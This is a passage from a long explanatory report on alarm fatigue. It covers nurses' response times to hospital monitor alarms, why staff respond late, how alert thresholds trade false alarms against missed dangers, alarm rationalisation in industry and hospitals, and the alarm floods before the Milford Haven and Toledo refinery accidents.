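| The nurse had one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two patients |
| The nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| The child was under the complex care service | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
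| The child had already had an alarm that needed action | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| No family member was in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes |

Nurses also responded faster earlier in their shifts, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*.

The second study deserves more weight on the effect of recent alarms, because it was larger and adjusted for more factors. It suggests that at least part of the first study's ward result came from differences between patients and workloads. But it doesn't rule out an effect that builds more slowly. Every nurse on a unit where 234 in 235 alarms need no action has learned how rarely alarms matter, and two hours of frequent alarms may add little to that. The gap between new and experienced nurses fits this explanation, although new nurses may simply be more anxious.

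The slow responses in both studies are also weaker evidence of danger than they appear, because almost all the alarms needed no action. The second study had only 50 actionable alarms, some of which sounded while a nurse was already in the room, so it could not show much about how long a child in trouble waits. The response time for lethal rhythms, 1.2 minutes, is more relevant, and it is much shorter than the overall median of 10.4 minutes.

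Evidence from adult patients is just as mixed. The *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* found only one other study that compared alarm exposure with response time, which Voepel-Lewis and others conducted on an adult surgical ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond for the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no difference to response time.

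Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, examined 396,011 alarms from two months at three Swedish emergency departments. About 85% were for technical faults such as a loose electrode. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most serious alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less serious ones. Both times rose when there were more alarms. At the rates the researchers estimated, 250 extra alarms an hour, roughly the difference between early morning and afternoon, would add about two seconds for the most serious alarms and 52 seconds for the less serious ones. Afternoons are busier in other ways too, so the extra alarms may cause only part of this small delay.

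### Deaths linked to alarms

Drew and colleagues recount a widely reported death at an American hospital in 2010. A patient's monitor raised several alarms for a low heart rate before the heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which they said had contributed to the death. That reading is reasonable, but the staff may also have been too far away to hear the alarms, or may have noticed them, meant to respond in a minute, and later forgotten them.

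National figures are totals of many such judgments. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, attribute these events to wrong or late responses and report 80 deaths. *Call for Decision Support for Electrocardiographic Alarm Administration* also gives 80 deaths and adds 13 cases of permanent harm. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a paper about a questionnaire on alarm fatigue, gives a larger figure of 566 deaths, taken from the databases of the Joint Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices.

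Hospitals largely choose whether to report such events, so these totals cannot give a death rate. A missed alarm enters the database only if someone connects it with the harm and decides to file a report, so many cases must be missing. In a survey of 166 Irish nurses that Lewandowska and colleagues summarise, 54% knew of an alarm-related adverse event at their workplace. Several nurses may have meant the same event, but the result still suggests that such events are more common than 98 reports from a whole country would imply.

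The totals can also overstate the role of alarm fatigue. A patient can die after an unanswered alarm because the volume was too low, the unit was short of staff, or the nurse was resuscitating someone else. The person writing the report knows the outcome and has to pick a cause. The databases also don't record how often staff responded in time, so they can't show whether units with more nonactionable alarms have more deaths. The reports do show that people die after unanswered alarms, which is enough reason to study the problem.

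### Why people respond late

People may respond late to alarms because repetition has dulled their senses, as the term "alarm fatigue" suggests, because they are sensibly discounting a signal that is usually wrong, or because they are busy. All three can be true of the same nurse on the same shift, but they lead to different predictions and remedies.

| Explanation | What should slow responses | What should happen with serious alarms that are usually right | Remedy |
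|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of sensitivity | The number of alarms heard, right or wrong | People miss these too | Fewer sounds, and time away from them |
| Discounting | A low share of alarms that prove right | People still answer quickly | More accurate alarms, or enough information to tell them apart |
| Workload | The number of other tasks | People answer quickly if they can drop something else | More staff or fewer tasks |

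Nurses often describe a loss of sensitivity to alarms. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a 2025 interview study in intensive care, one nurse compared it to building up a tolerance. Response times offer less support for this explanation. If repetition made nurses less sensitive to alarms in general, they should also respond slowly to the most serious ones, yet nurses in Philadelphia and Sweden answered those much faster than the rest. Questionnaire results don't clearly support the explanation either. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 German nurses in 2024, and those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

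#### Discounting an unreliable signal

Most of the Philadelphia results look like discounting. Nurses responded faster to alarms that were more likely to matter, such as those for lethal rhythms or from children who had already needed help. They responded more slowly when a relative was in the room and could presumably call out if something was wrong. Bonafide's team similarly suggested that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to mean danger (Healio). A nurse in Sweden told Johansson and colleagues that after enough alarms about nothing, staff assume the next one is also about nothing.

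Laboratory work supports the same conclusion. Bonafide and colleagues cite two experiments from 1995 to support the claim that people quickly learn to ignore alarms, or to answer them more slowly, when many are false. Getty and others examined how response time depends on a warning system's *positive predictive value*, the share of its warnings that are right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton studied *probability matching*, in which people answer roughly the share of alarms that they expect to be true.

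Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes the true alarms from the false ones. Suppose that 20 alarms in 100 are true. Someone who matches answers 20 of the 100, and on average only four of those are true, so 16 emergencies go unanswered. As with pushing a message, checking an alarm is worthwhile only if the likely benefit outweighs the drawbacks. That comparison is the same for all alarms that look alike, so the best policy is to answer all of them or none. With one alarm in five true, a person should answer them all if missing a true alarm is more than five times as bad as a wasted trip.

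Nurses usually have clues about whether an alarm is correct, which makes selective answering much more sensible. In San Francisco, an alarm for ventricular fibrillation was about 20 times as likely to be correct as one for ventricular bradycardia. A nurse who ran for the first and finished a task before checking the second would be using that difference well. Discounting alarms becomes dangerous when the clues are poor, because nurses will respond to a correct alarm the same way they respond to the 99 useless ones that look exactly like it.

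#### Workload

On the children's ward in the 2015 study, one alarm in 100 was actionable. If each check took two minutes, a nurse would spend more than three hours checking for every alarm that needed action. A nurse with four patients could not keep that up, even if they accepted that every alarm was worth checking. In the second study, nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more than two. This difference was among the largest in the study, and it would probably exist even if every alarm were correct.

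Alarm load and workload are hard to separate because they rise together. *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments* (2026) collected 184 staff ratings of both and found a moderate correlation of 0.53. A researcher who counts alarms without measuring workload will tend to blame the alarms for some delays that come from being busy. A researcher could also blame workload for delays that come from alarms, since responding to alarms is part of the work. Lewandowska and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes 35% of an intensive care nurse's time.

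Voepel-Lewis found that total alarms mattered and false ones did not, which is easier to explain by workload or lost sensitivity than by discounting. The second Philadelphia study points towards discounting and workload. On balance, discounting and workload have better support than lost sensitivity, at least over a few hours. A hospital that accepted this would put less effort into reminding nurses to stay vigilant and more into making alarms accurate and distinguishable and giving nurses time to answer them.

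#### Acting on a sound and relying on silence

Psychologists distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is relaxing or turning to other work while it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance. Missed events should mainly reduce reliance, because a person who has found an emergency that the monitor missed has reason to keep checking. But false alarms may also reduce reliance, because someone who decides after many of them that the monitor is useless may stop trusting its silence.

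Low compliance combined with high reliance is especially dangerous. A nurse in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly fell. Somebody had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but did not recover as well as the staff had hoped. Silencing seems to be common. In the four surveys that Lewandowska and colleagues compare, 79% to 100% of nurses agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to turn alarms off when they shouldn't.

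The response-time studies measured only compliance, since timing began when an alarm sounded. They could not show whether nurses checked on patients less often between alarms because a monitor was running. This gap matters when considering less sensitive alarms. Fewer false alarms should improve compliance, but if the monitor also misses more emergencies, staff who still rely on it to alert them will discover those emergencies late.

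### Defining and measuring alarm fatigue

*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025) reviewed 32 publications to propose a harmonised definition. Most described repeated exposure to frequent or nonactionable alarms that leads to sensory overload, emotional strain, and gradual desensitisation or reduced responsiveness. This endangers patients by raising the risk of late or inadequate responses.

A definition with those elements covers what staff experience, but it is hard to test because it combines a cause, a feeling, a behaviour and a consequence. These don't always occur together, since a nurse can find the noise exhausting and still answer every alarm promptly, or feel calm and ignore most of them. The definition also assumes that alarms cause the decline in response, which is disputed. A narrower definition that covers only the decline leaves open whether the person has lost sensitivity or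 is making a reasonable judgment.

Questionnaires mainly measure the feeling of alarm fatigue. The Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire, used in the German survey, covers the stress that alarms cause and how staff cope with them. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that nobody had used it to test whether changing the alarms helps. They also say it is unknown whether reducing nonactionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue, although much of the effort to cut alarms assumes that it does.

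The same difficulty affects the pop-ups and other alerts that doctors see on a computer. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of such alerts. Only one contained an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning a rule for deciding whether it is present, and that review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. The reviews most often reported the number of alerts (12 reviews) and the share that doctors overrode, meaning they dismissed the alert and carried on (10). Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

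Without that last piece of information, an override rate can be misleading. Suppose two doctors each get 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are right. The first follows those 50 and overrides the other 950. The second clicks through without reading and happens to follow 100, of which five are right. The first doctor has the higher override rate, 95% compared with 90%, but has made no mistakes, while the second has missed 45 of the 50 correct alerts.

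Ray and colleagues suggest testing for alarm fatigue by comparing override rates between types of alert. If doctors were fatigued, they should override every type at a similar rate, whatever its relevance. In a study they discuss, the rates differed considerably. Doctors inappropriately overrode drug interaction warnings more often than any other type, but these warnings did not have the most overrides in total. Doctors seem to have underestimated how much these warnings mattered. If so, showing the severity of an interaction more clearly might work better than cutting warnings, which could remove some that doctors need.

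They propose measuring alert fatigue directly by tracking how often people respond appropriately. Alert fatigue would be a statistically significant and lasting fall in that rate from an earlier baseline, after adjusting for other influences such as workload. They say the proposal still needs testing. This measure is clearly better than counting overrides, because the careful doctor in the example would score 100% on the alerts that mattered and the careless one 10%.

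The measure has practical problems, however. A hospital whose monitors have been sounding for 20 years has no baseline from before the noise, though it could follow newly hired staff from their first week. The measure also doesn't distinguish lost sensitivity from discounting, since either would lower the response to alerts that turn out to be right. To reliably detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the response to actionable alarms, researchers would need about 200 such alarms before the fall and 200 after it. On a ward where one alarm in 100 is actionable, somebody would have to judge about 40,000 alarms. Bonafide's team needed 210 hours of video to collect about 5,000, so automatic sorting of the kind the Charité researchers are developing may be needed before anyone can measure alarm fatigue routinely.

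## Deciding what deserves an alert

Most of the hospital monitor alarms that researchers checked were false or needed no action. Even a good monitor can produce this result, because when danger is rare enough, nearly all the alarms from a detector that judges 95% of cases correctly are false.

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 95% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe cases. Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of about 1.9%. A person who answers every alert handles about 53 false ones for each true one.

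In general, if *r* is the share of cases that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags, and *f* the share of safe cases that it flags, then

positive predictive value = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When dangerous cases are rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alerts that are true. Catching all of them would raise that share from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the proportion of safe cases flagged would raise it to 3.7%. For half the alerts to be true, the detector could flag only about one safe case in 1,000.

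Raising *r*, the share of monitored cases that are dangerous, can help more than improving the detector. If 1 case in 10 were dangerous, 68% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. A hospital can raise *r* by taking monitors off patients who no longer need them.

### Setting the threshold

Most detectors measure something on a scale and raise an alert when the reading passes a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more dangerous cases. The table shows the size of this tradeoff at four thresholds, each applied to the same 100,000 cases. It assumes that readings from safe and dangerous cases form two bell curves of equal width, which overlap just enough to give the 95% and 5% above.

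| Safe cases flagged | False alerts | Dangerous cases missed, out of 100 | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 5 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 17 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 42 | 37% |

Choosing among these rows requires judging how bad a missed case is compared with a false alert. Moving from 5% to 1% avoids 3,996 false alerts but misses 12 more dangerous cases, so it is worthwhile if a missed case is less than about 330 times as bad as a false alert. Moving from 1% to 0.1% avoids another 899 false alerts but misses another 25 cases, so it is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than 36 times as bad. A team that thinks one missed case is as bad as 100 false alerts should choose the 1% row.

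The same reasoning applies to a single case. If *M* is the harm of a missed case, *F* the harm of a false alert, and *p* the probability that this case is dangerous, an alert is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If *M* is 100 times *F*, the detector should raise an alert whenever the probability exceeds about 1%. Most of those alerts will be false, and the team should expect that.

*F* should also include any effect on how people respond to later alerts, which is hard to measure. If staff act on 70% of alerts at the 5% setting, they reach about 67 of the dangerous cases. At the 1% setting, they would reach about as many by acting on 80% of alerts. The stricter threshold would therefore help more patients if it raised the response rate by more than ten percentage points, even though the detector misses more dangerous cases.

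Changing a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but new information can reduce false alerts with fewer added misses. Suppose a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, had to confirm every alert at the 5% setting. That would leave 90 true alerts and about 250 false ones. The 1% row has four times as many false alerts, and it misses 17 cases instead of ten. Real checks are seldom independent, since a loose sensor can give the same wrong reading twice. But many false readings last only seconds, so waiting to see whether a reading persists can serve as an easy second check.

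### Alarm rationalisation

Refineries and chemical plants decide which alarms to keep through a procedure called *alarm rationalisation*. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, describes it as a review of potential alarms against a written policy. A team of experts from several disciplines selects the alarms, with advice from the operators, and records the reason for each. A message that requires no operator action does not qualify as an alarm.

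For each proposed alarm, the team asks what the operator should do, how long they have to do it, and what will happen if nobody does it. The answers for an imaginary plant might look like this.

| Proposed alarm | What should the operator do? | How long is there? | What follows otherwise? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank nearly full | Close the inlet valve | 20 minutes | Flammable liquid overflows | High-priority alarm |
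| Filter partly blocked | Switch to the spare filter | 4 hours | Output falls | Low-priority alarm |
| Pressure far too high | Nothing would be fast enough | 5 seconds | The vessel bursts | Automatic shutdown |
| Standby pump running | Nothing | No limit | Nothing | Log entry |
| Pump stopped; flow low | Restart the pump, in both cases | 30 minutes | A batch spoils | One medium-priority alarm instead of two |

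An alarm's priority depends on the consequence and the time available to respond. The IChemE guidance suggests that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If a plant has many more high-priority alarms than this, either it is grossly unsafe or the priorities are wrong.

The time available also helps set the threshold. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator takes about ten minutes on average to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. If the tank's level rises by half a percentage point a minute, the alarm has to sound by the time the tank is 95% full. Sounding it at 90% leaves a margin for a slow response. An alarm set at 70% would leave an hour but go off during ordinary filling.

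Removing an alarm doesn't require discarding the information. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide for industrial plants, classifies "events" and "prompts" separately from alarms. The entry about the standby pump can stay in a log for the maintenance staff.

A full review takes a lot of work, so an existing plant may start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. Some of these chatter, switching on and off as a reading hovers around the threshold. A short delay often stops the chatter, as does a *deadband*, which might start the tank alarm at 90% and clear it only when the level falls below 88%. Before changing any settings, the team can work out which alarms the new ones would have produced over the past month or year.

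A review that starts with bad actors finds the most frequent alarms, which are not always the useless ones. It will miss an alarm that has no operator response but sounds only when the plant is in trouble, and that alarm will add to the operator's load when the operator is least able to handle it. Written reasons for each alarm also matter, because in older plants it is often unclear why an alarm exists, and nobody can judge whether it is safe to remove one without knowing its purpose.

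### The paging rule in software operations

Many software teams follow a stricter rule and let a program page an engineer only for an urgent problem that needs human judgment. A disk that will fill up in three weeks goes on a list for working hours. If a disk will fill up in two hours and a program can safely delete temporary files to free space, it does so without paging anyone. The program pages an engineer if a disk is filling quickly for no known reason.

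An alarm that tells an operator to close a valve would pass a plant's review but fail this test, because the response is always the same. The standards differ partly because restarting a web server unnecessarily does little damage, while closing a valve by mistake can disrupt a whole plant, so it may be worth having a person confirm the problem first.

Software seems able to handle many of the alerts in remote health care. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency in Remote Patient Monitoring Programs* (2025) estimates that automated workflows could process about 86% of the alerts in one monitoring programme.

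Automatic responses can also hide a worsening fault. If a program restarts a failing service 50 times a night without paging anyone, nobody looks for the cause. The program should count its restarts and put the service on the working-hours list when there are too many.

### Cutting alarms in hospitals

ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* describes a six-week trial in which a team at Boston Medical Center came close to alarm rationalisation on a heart ward. Many low-level "warning" alarms stopped by themselves when the reading recovered, so nurses had learned to wait, and the same alarms kept coming back. The team decided that every audible alarm should call for immediate action. It turned some warnings into silent messages and raised others to "crisis" level. When a crisis alarm sounded, a nurse had to go to the patient and either deal with the problem or, if a second nurse agreed,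 adjust the limits to suit that patient.

The team also widened the default heart-rate limits from 50–120 beats a minute to 45–130 and had nurses change the electrodes daily. Audible alarms fell from nearly 90,000 a week to just under 10,000.

The *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* covers eight studies of such changes, each at a single hospital. Only five measured harm to patients. The table shows five of the eight studies, including the one from Boston.

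| Change | Design | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% | Randomised trial in a recovery room | 61% fewer | More cases of low oxygen lasting over a minute (6% compared with 2%) |
| Disposable electrode wires | Randomised trial on heart units | 29% fewer alarms about lost signals or loose wires | No harm found |
| Fresh electrodes every day | Before and after | 46% fewer | Not measured |
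| Wider limits, delays, fresh electrodes and earlier removal of monitors | Counts over time on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed emergencies found |
| Boston's changes | Before and after | 89% fewer audible alarms | No rise in adverse events |

The only randomised trial of a wider alarm limit took place in a recovery room, and it found harm. Patients there are waking from an anaesthetic, and a nurse who hears an alarm at 88% oxygen saturation can rouse them and tell them to breathe. The alarms between 85% and 90% were probably useful in that room, though the same readings might need no response elsewhere.

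#### Delays that shorten as the danger grows

The recovery-room researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have cut alarms by about as much as the lower limit, but would also have delayed the detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2022) describes how Stanford's children's hospital dealt with this by making the delay shorter for lower readings. In the main scheme, the monitor waited 60 seconds if blood oxygen was between 80% and 89%, 30 seconds in the 70s and 15 seconds in the 60s, and sounded at once below 60%.

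The hospital also raised the upper limit for breathing rate to 100 breaths a minute and relied on a separate alarm to detect breathing that had almost stopped. The average number of daily alarms per monitored patient fell from 25.7 to 8.7 on the heart ward and from 19.1 to 6.2 in intensive care. Emergencies did not become more frequent in the following year. But families reported more alarms and worse sleep than before, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be due to differences in the patients and to the pandemic.

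Philips' *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (2026) summarises the team's full results, which appeared in 2025. The median number of alarms fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% on the heart ward, and a reduction of 74% remained after two years. Resuscitations, emergency transfers and deaths did not increase. Philips sells patient monitors, so it has an interest in such results, but the lasting reduction is still notable because many improvement projects lose their gains once the team stops watching.

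A separate summary from Philips (2026) describes another children's hospital, where a combination of measures reduced alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Calls to the emergency team and transfers to intensive care did not change.

Monitors can also average the signal over a longer period, which smooths out brief dips. *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* warns that this may hide real swings in a newborn's oxygen level. Delaying the alarm seems better in this respect, because the screen still shows the true reading during the delay.

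#### Default limits and limits for each patient

In *Beyond the beeps*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, UCSF Health in San Francisco reports that it lowered the oxygen alarm limit for adults from 92% to 88% on two units and that alarms fell by 70%. A drop of that size was almost certain, since 70% of the earlier alarms had involved readings that never fell below 88%. For patients who did reach 88%, the alarm came only 11 seconds later than before. But that delay doesn't account for patients who settle at 89%, because they no longer set off an alarm at all. UCSF tracked harm and calls for urgent help during the pilot, which is the right way to look for such cases.

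A children's hospital in Kansas City made a smaller change, lowering its default oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 88%. This reduced oxygen alarms by only 18%, from 30.6 to 25.1 per patient per day, according to a study covered in Healio's *Changing defaults could help hospitals reduce pulse oximetry alarm fatigue* (2023). New defaults don't affect patients whose doctors have ordered other limits. UCSF checked the orders by hand and paged doctors to correct them, which may explain part of the difference.

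Setting alarm limits for each patient should remove alarms more precisely, but it takes more of the nurses' time. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management in Intensive Care Units* (2026) cites a US study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% cut nonactionable alarms by 43% without apparent harm. Giving nurses the authority to make such adjustments may not change much by itself. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that after an Israeli hospital did this, staff responded to 69% of alarms in children's intensive care, up from 65%, and to 50% in adult intensive care, the same as before. The study did not set out to reduce the number of alarms or measure harm to patients.

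Some hospitals have chosen a tolerable number of alarms and then set the alarm limits to match. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities in the Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring of In-Hospital Patients* describes a pilot with 736 neurological patients, in which staff adjusted the limits over four rounds to get close to two alarms per patient per day, and reached 2.3. Deaths and transfers to intensive care were lower than in the five months before monitoring began, though the differences could be due to chance. The target makes the workload bearable, but it doesn't account for the harm caused by missed events. If patients became sicker, keeping to the target would mean missing more emergencies.

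#### Taking away fall alarms

The most careful recent test of removing alarms involved pads on beds and chairs that warn nurses when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Earlier research found that 52% of these alarms were false and that a nurse outside the room took 65 seconds on average to respond, by which time the patient may well have fallen.

Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomised 18 wards in Melbourne to reduce or eliminate the alarms, starting in different months. Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians openly compared *M* with *F* by deciding that the alarms would have to prevent two falls per 1,000 patient-days to justify their expense, the staff time they took and the lost sleep.

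On wards that reduced the alarms, falls rose by an estimated 0.22 per 1,000 patient-days, with an upper confidence limit just under the committee's limit of two. On wards told to eliminate them, the estimated increase was 0.90 and the upper confidence limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Those wards were alarm-free in only 29 of 45 monthly counts. Staff on the "reduced" wards more often placed patients where they could see them from outside the room, which may have made up for some of the missing alarms. The trial narrowly supports using fewer fall alarms but does not settle whether wards can do without them.

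Few studies of monitor alarms have tested for harm this thoroughly. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and concluded that the effects of alarm-management strategies on safety remain uncertain. Hospitals can clearly remove most of their alarms. The evidence that they can do so safely is encouraging for graded delays in children's hospitals but much more limited for adult intensive care.

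#### The US accreditation rule

To be accredited by the Joint Commission, an American hospital must identify its most important alarms, under a requirement in *National Performance Goals* (2025) that took effect in January 2026. The hospital must consider its staff's views, the risk if nobody answers, its own record of incidents, published guidance, and whether an alarm is needed or merely adds to noise and fatigue. It must then write policies on suitable settings, who may change an alarm or switch it off and when, how staff respond, and checking that individual alarms work.

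The Joint Commission's National Performance Goals replaced an older set without adding requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025). The alarm rule sets no maximum number of alarms and does not require hospitals to measure harm after changing their settings. Leaving the limits to each hospital is reasonable because a recovery room differs so much from a ward, but a hospital could probably meet the rule's written requirements without removing any alarms.

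### The alarm that would have mattered

Many people resist removing alarms because a removed alarm might have saved somebody, and they are right that this can happen. In the earlier calculation, moving from the 5% to the 1% setting leaves 12 more dangerous cases without an alert, and the same kind of loss occurred among real patients in the recovery-room trial.

The harm is also easier to overlook than the drop in noise, because a missed event leaves no alert in the log. Short trials are weak evidence of safety. If a 24-patient unit uses new settings for six weeks (about 1,000 patient-days) without a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 patient-days.

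Van de Ruit (2025) interviewed four nurses and a psychologist at a Dutch children's hospital for *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit* and found that nonactionable alarms, which call for no treatment, can still serve as early warnings. For example, three brief dips in a child's oxygen level within an hour may need no treatment but still be a reason to check on the child. The thesis also tried to train a program to identify actionable alarms from patients' vital signs. The best version did no better than chance, probably in part because it was trained on data from only 26 patients and had no information about the clinical context.

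Keeping every alarm also harms patients, because an unanswered alarm is no better than one that never sounded. This answers the objection only to the extent that people respond better when there are fewer alarms, which hospitals have rarely measured. It therefore makes sense to start with changes that remove no real warnings, such as using fresh electrodes and merging duplicate alarms. Widening alarm limits should come later and needs more safeguards.

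One safeguard is to test the change on old data first. *An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes replaying stored readings with different limits and delays to count the alarms each would have produced. The system can then apply the new settings on a few units while silently recording every alarm the old settings would have raised. A trial also needs a rule for stopping. Pu and colleagues checked the fall rates every month against the committee's margin, and the rates stayed within it.

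Another safeguard is to review each emergency that occurs under the new settings. The silent record shows whether the old alarm would have sounded and how much sooner. If it would have given a useful warning, the reviewers should also count how often it would have sounded for nothing. Otherwise, they will restore every alarm that preceded an emergency and bring back the false alarms that the new settings removed.

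#### Alerts that state how likely they are

The system can also keep doubtful alerts and label them as such. With a single threshold, a borderline reading and an extreme one produce the same alert, but a *graded alert* shows the recipient roughly how likely the danger is. The system could use the two stricter thresholds to divide the 5,090 alerts from the 5% setting into three grades.

| Grade | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | How to send it |
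|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 58 | 100 | 37% | Page someone at once |
| Middle | 25 | 899 | 2.7% | Put it on a list that someone checks every hour |
| Low | 12 | 3,996 | 0.3% | Keep it in a log for reviews of missed events |

The pager now goes off 158 times instead of 5,090, and more than a third of those pages signal real danger. The other 37 true alerts are still recorded, and someone will see 25 of them within the hour. That may be too late for a patient who has stopped breathing, so the middle grade suits only dangers that develop slowly.

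People will learn to discount the stated likelihood if it is inaccurate, and the suicide-risk model in the Tennessee clinics seems to have overstated the danger. The quieter grades of alert also work only if people look at them, and clinicians there seldom responded to a warning that was only a line in a panel. If nobody checks the hourly list, putting the 25 dangerous cases on it has the same effect as removing the alert.

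## Alarm load and alarm floods in control rooms and remote operations centres

Stricter thresholds reduce the number of alerts over a month, but the rest can still arrive together. In an industrial control room, alarms usually do, because one fault disturbs many measurements.

An *alarm flood* is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. For example, if the pump that feeds a distillation tower stops, a low-flow alarm goes off. Over the next few minutes, the level falls in the tower and rises in the tank that supplies the pump, and the temperature climbs because the heater has less liquid to heat. Every sensor reading is correct, and every alarm could have passed a review on its own. But the operator gets a dozen alarms about one stopped pump while trying to work out what happened, talking to colleagues by radio and taking over controls that normally run automatically.

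The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's accident report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), includes data that show how strongly alarms cluster. In January 2022, eight months before the accident, one operator's console at the refinery, near Toledo, Ohio, averaged 4.85 alarms an hour. About eight times that month, it received more than ten alarms in a single ten-minute period. If alarms had arrived independently of one another at the average rate, this would have happened about once in 16,000 years.

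### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Most of them shut down, but staff tried to keep one large unit running. A valve on the outlet of one of its vessels was shut while pumps kept pushing liquid hydrocarbons in. The liquid backed up into the flare system, which is meant to burn off waste gas, and broke a corroded pipe. About five hours after the storm, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

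In the 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists the excessive number of alarms among the reasons they responded less effectively.

The control system also showed the shut valve as open. The operators could have found the blockage by comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out, but the control panel's graphics had no process overview that made this easy. The vessel had been overfilling for hours by the time the last 275 alarms arrived, so fewer alarms in the final 11 minutes might not have prevented the explosion. A better display earlier in the day, or a decision to shut the unit down, probably would have prevented it.

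### Toledo, 2022

The Toledo accident followed a similar course. On 20 September 2022 an upset in one part of the refinery spread to others, and by evening the operators were struggling with a crude oil distillation tower. A drum at the top of the tower was filling with naphtha, a light, flammable liquid. To relieve it, an operator opened a valve that sent naphtha to a neighbouring gas plant. The naphtha filled a tower there, overflowed through a bypass pipe and ran into the fuel gas mix drum, which supplies gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers. Two employees drained liquid from the drum onto the ground. The vapour caught fire and killed them.

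| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 7:00 am | Alarms pass ten in ten minutes, and stay at or above that rate for all but two ten-minute periods until the fire |
| About 4:50 pm | The night shift begins; from then on, between 24 and 281 alarms arrive every ten minutes |
| 5:41 pm | An operator opens the valve to the gas plant |
| 6:10 pm | A high-priority alarm reports a high level in the fuel gas mix drum |
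| 6:17 pm | A second alarm reports a very high level, and an operator radios the staff outside |
| 6:30 pm | The alarm for high flow into the drum sounds 22 times in one minute |
| 6:46 pm | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 pm | Operators close the valve to the gas plant |

In 12 hours the console, which one operator normally staffed, recorded 3,712 alarms, about one every 12 seconds. One of the operators told investigators, "At this point, almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in."

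The information needed to find the source of the liquid was on the screen. In the last 75 minutes, the most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant into the drum, but the Safety Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Other information was missing or misleading. One operator had temporarily hidden the two high-level alarms for the gas plant's tower, which was overflowing. After a recent change to another drum's instruments, water would overflow a pipe inside that drum at a reading of 69% instead of 100%. The change was unintentional, so nobody had told the operators about it.

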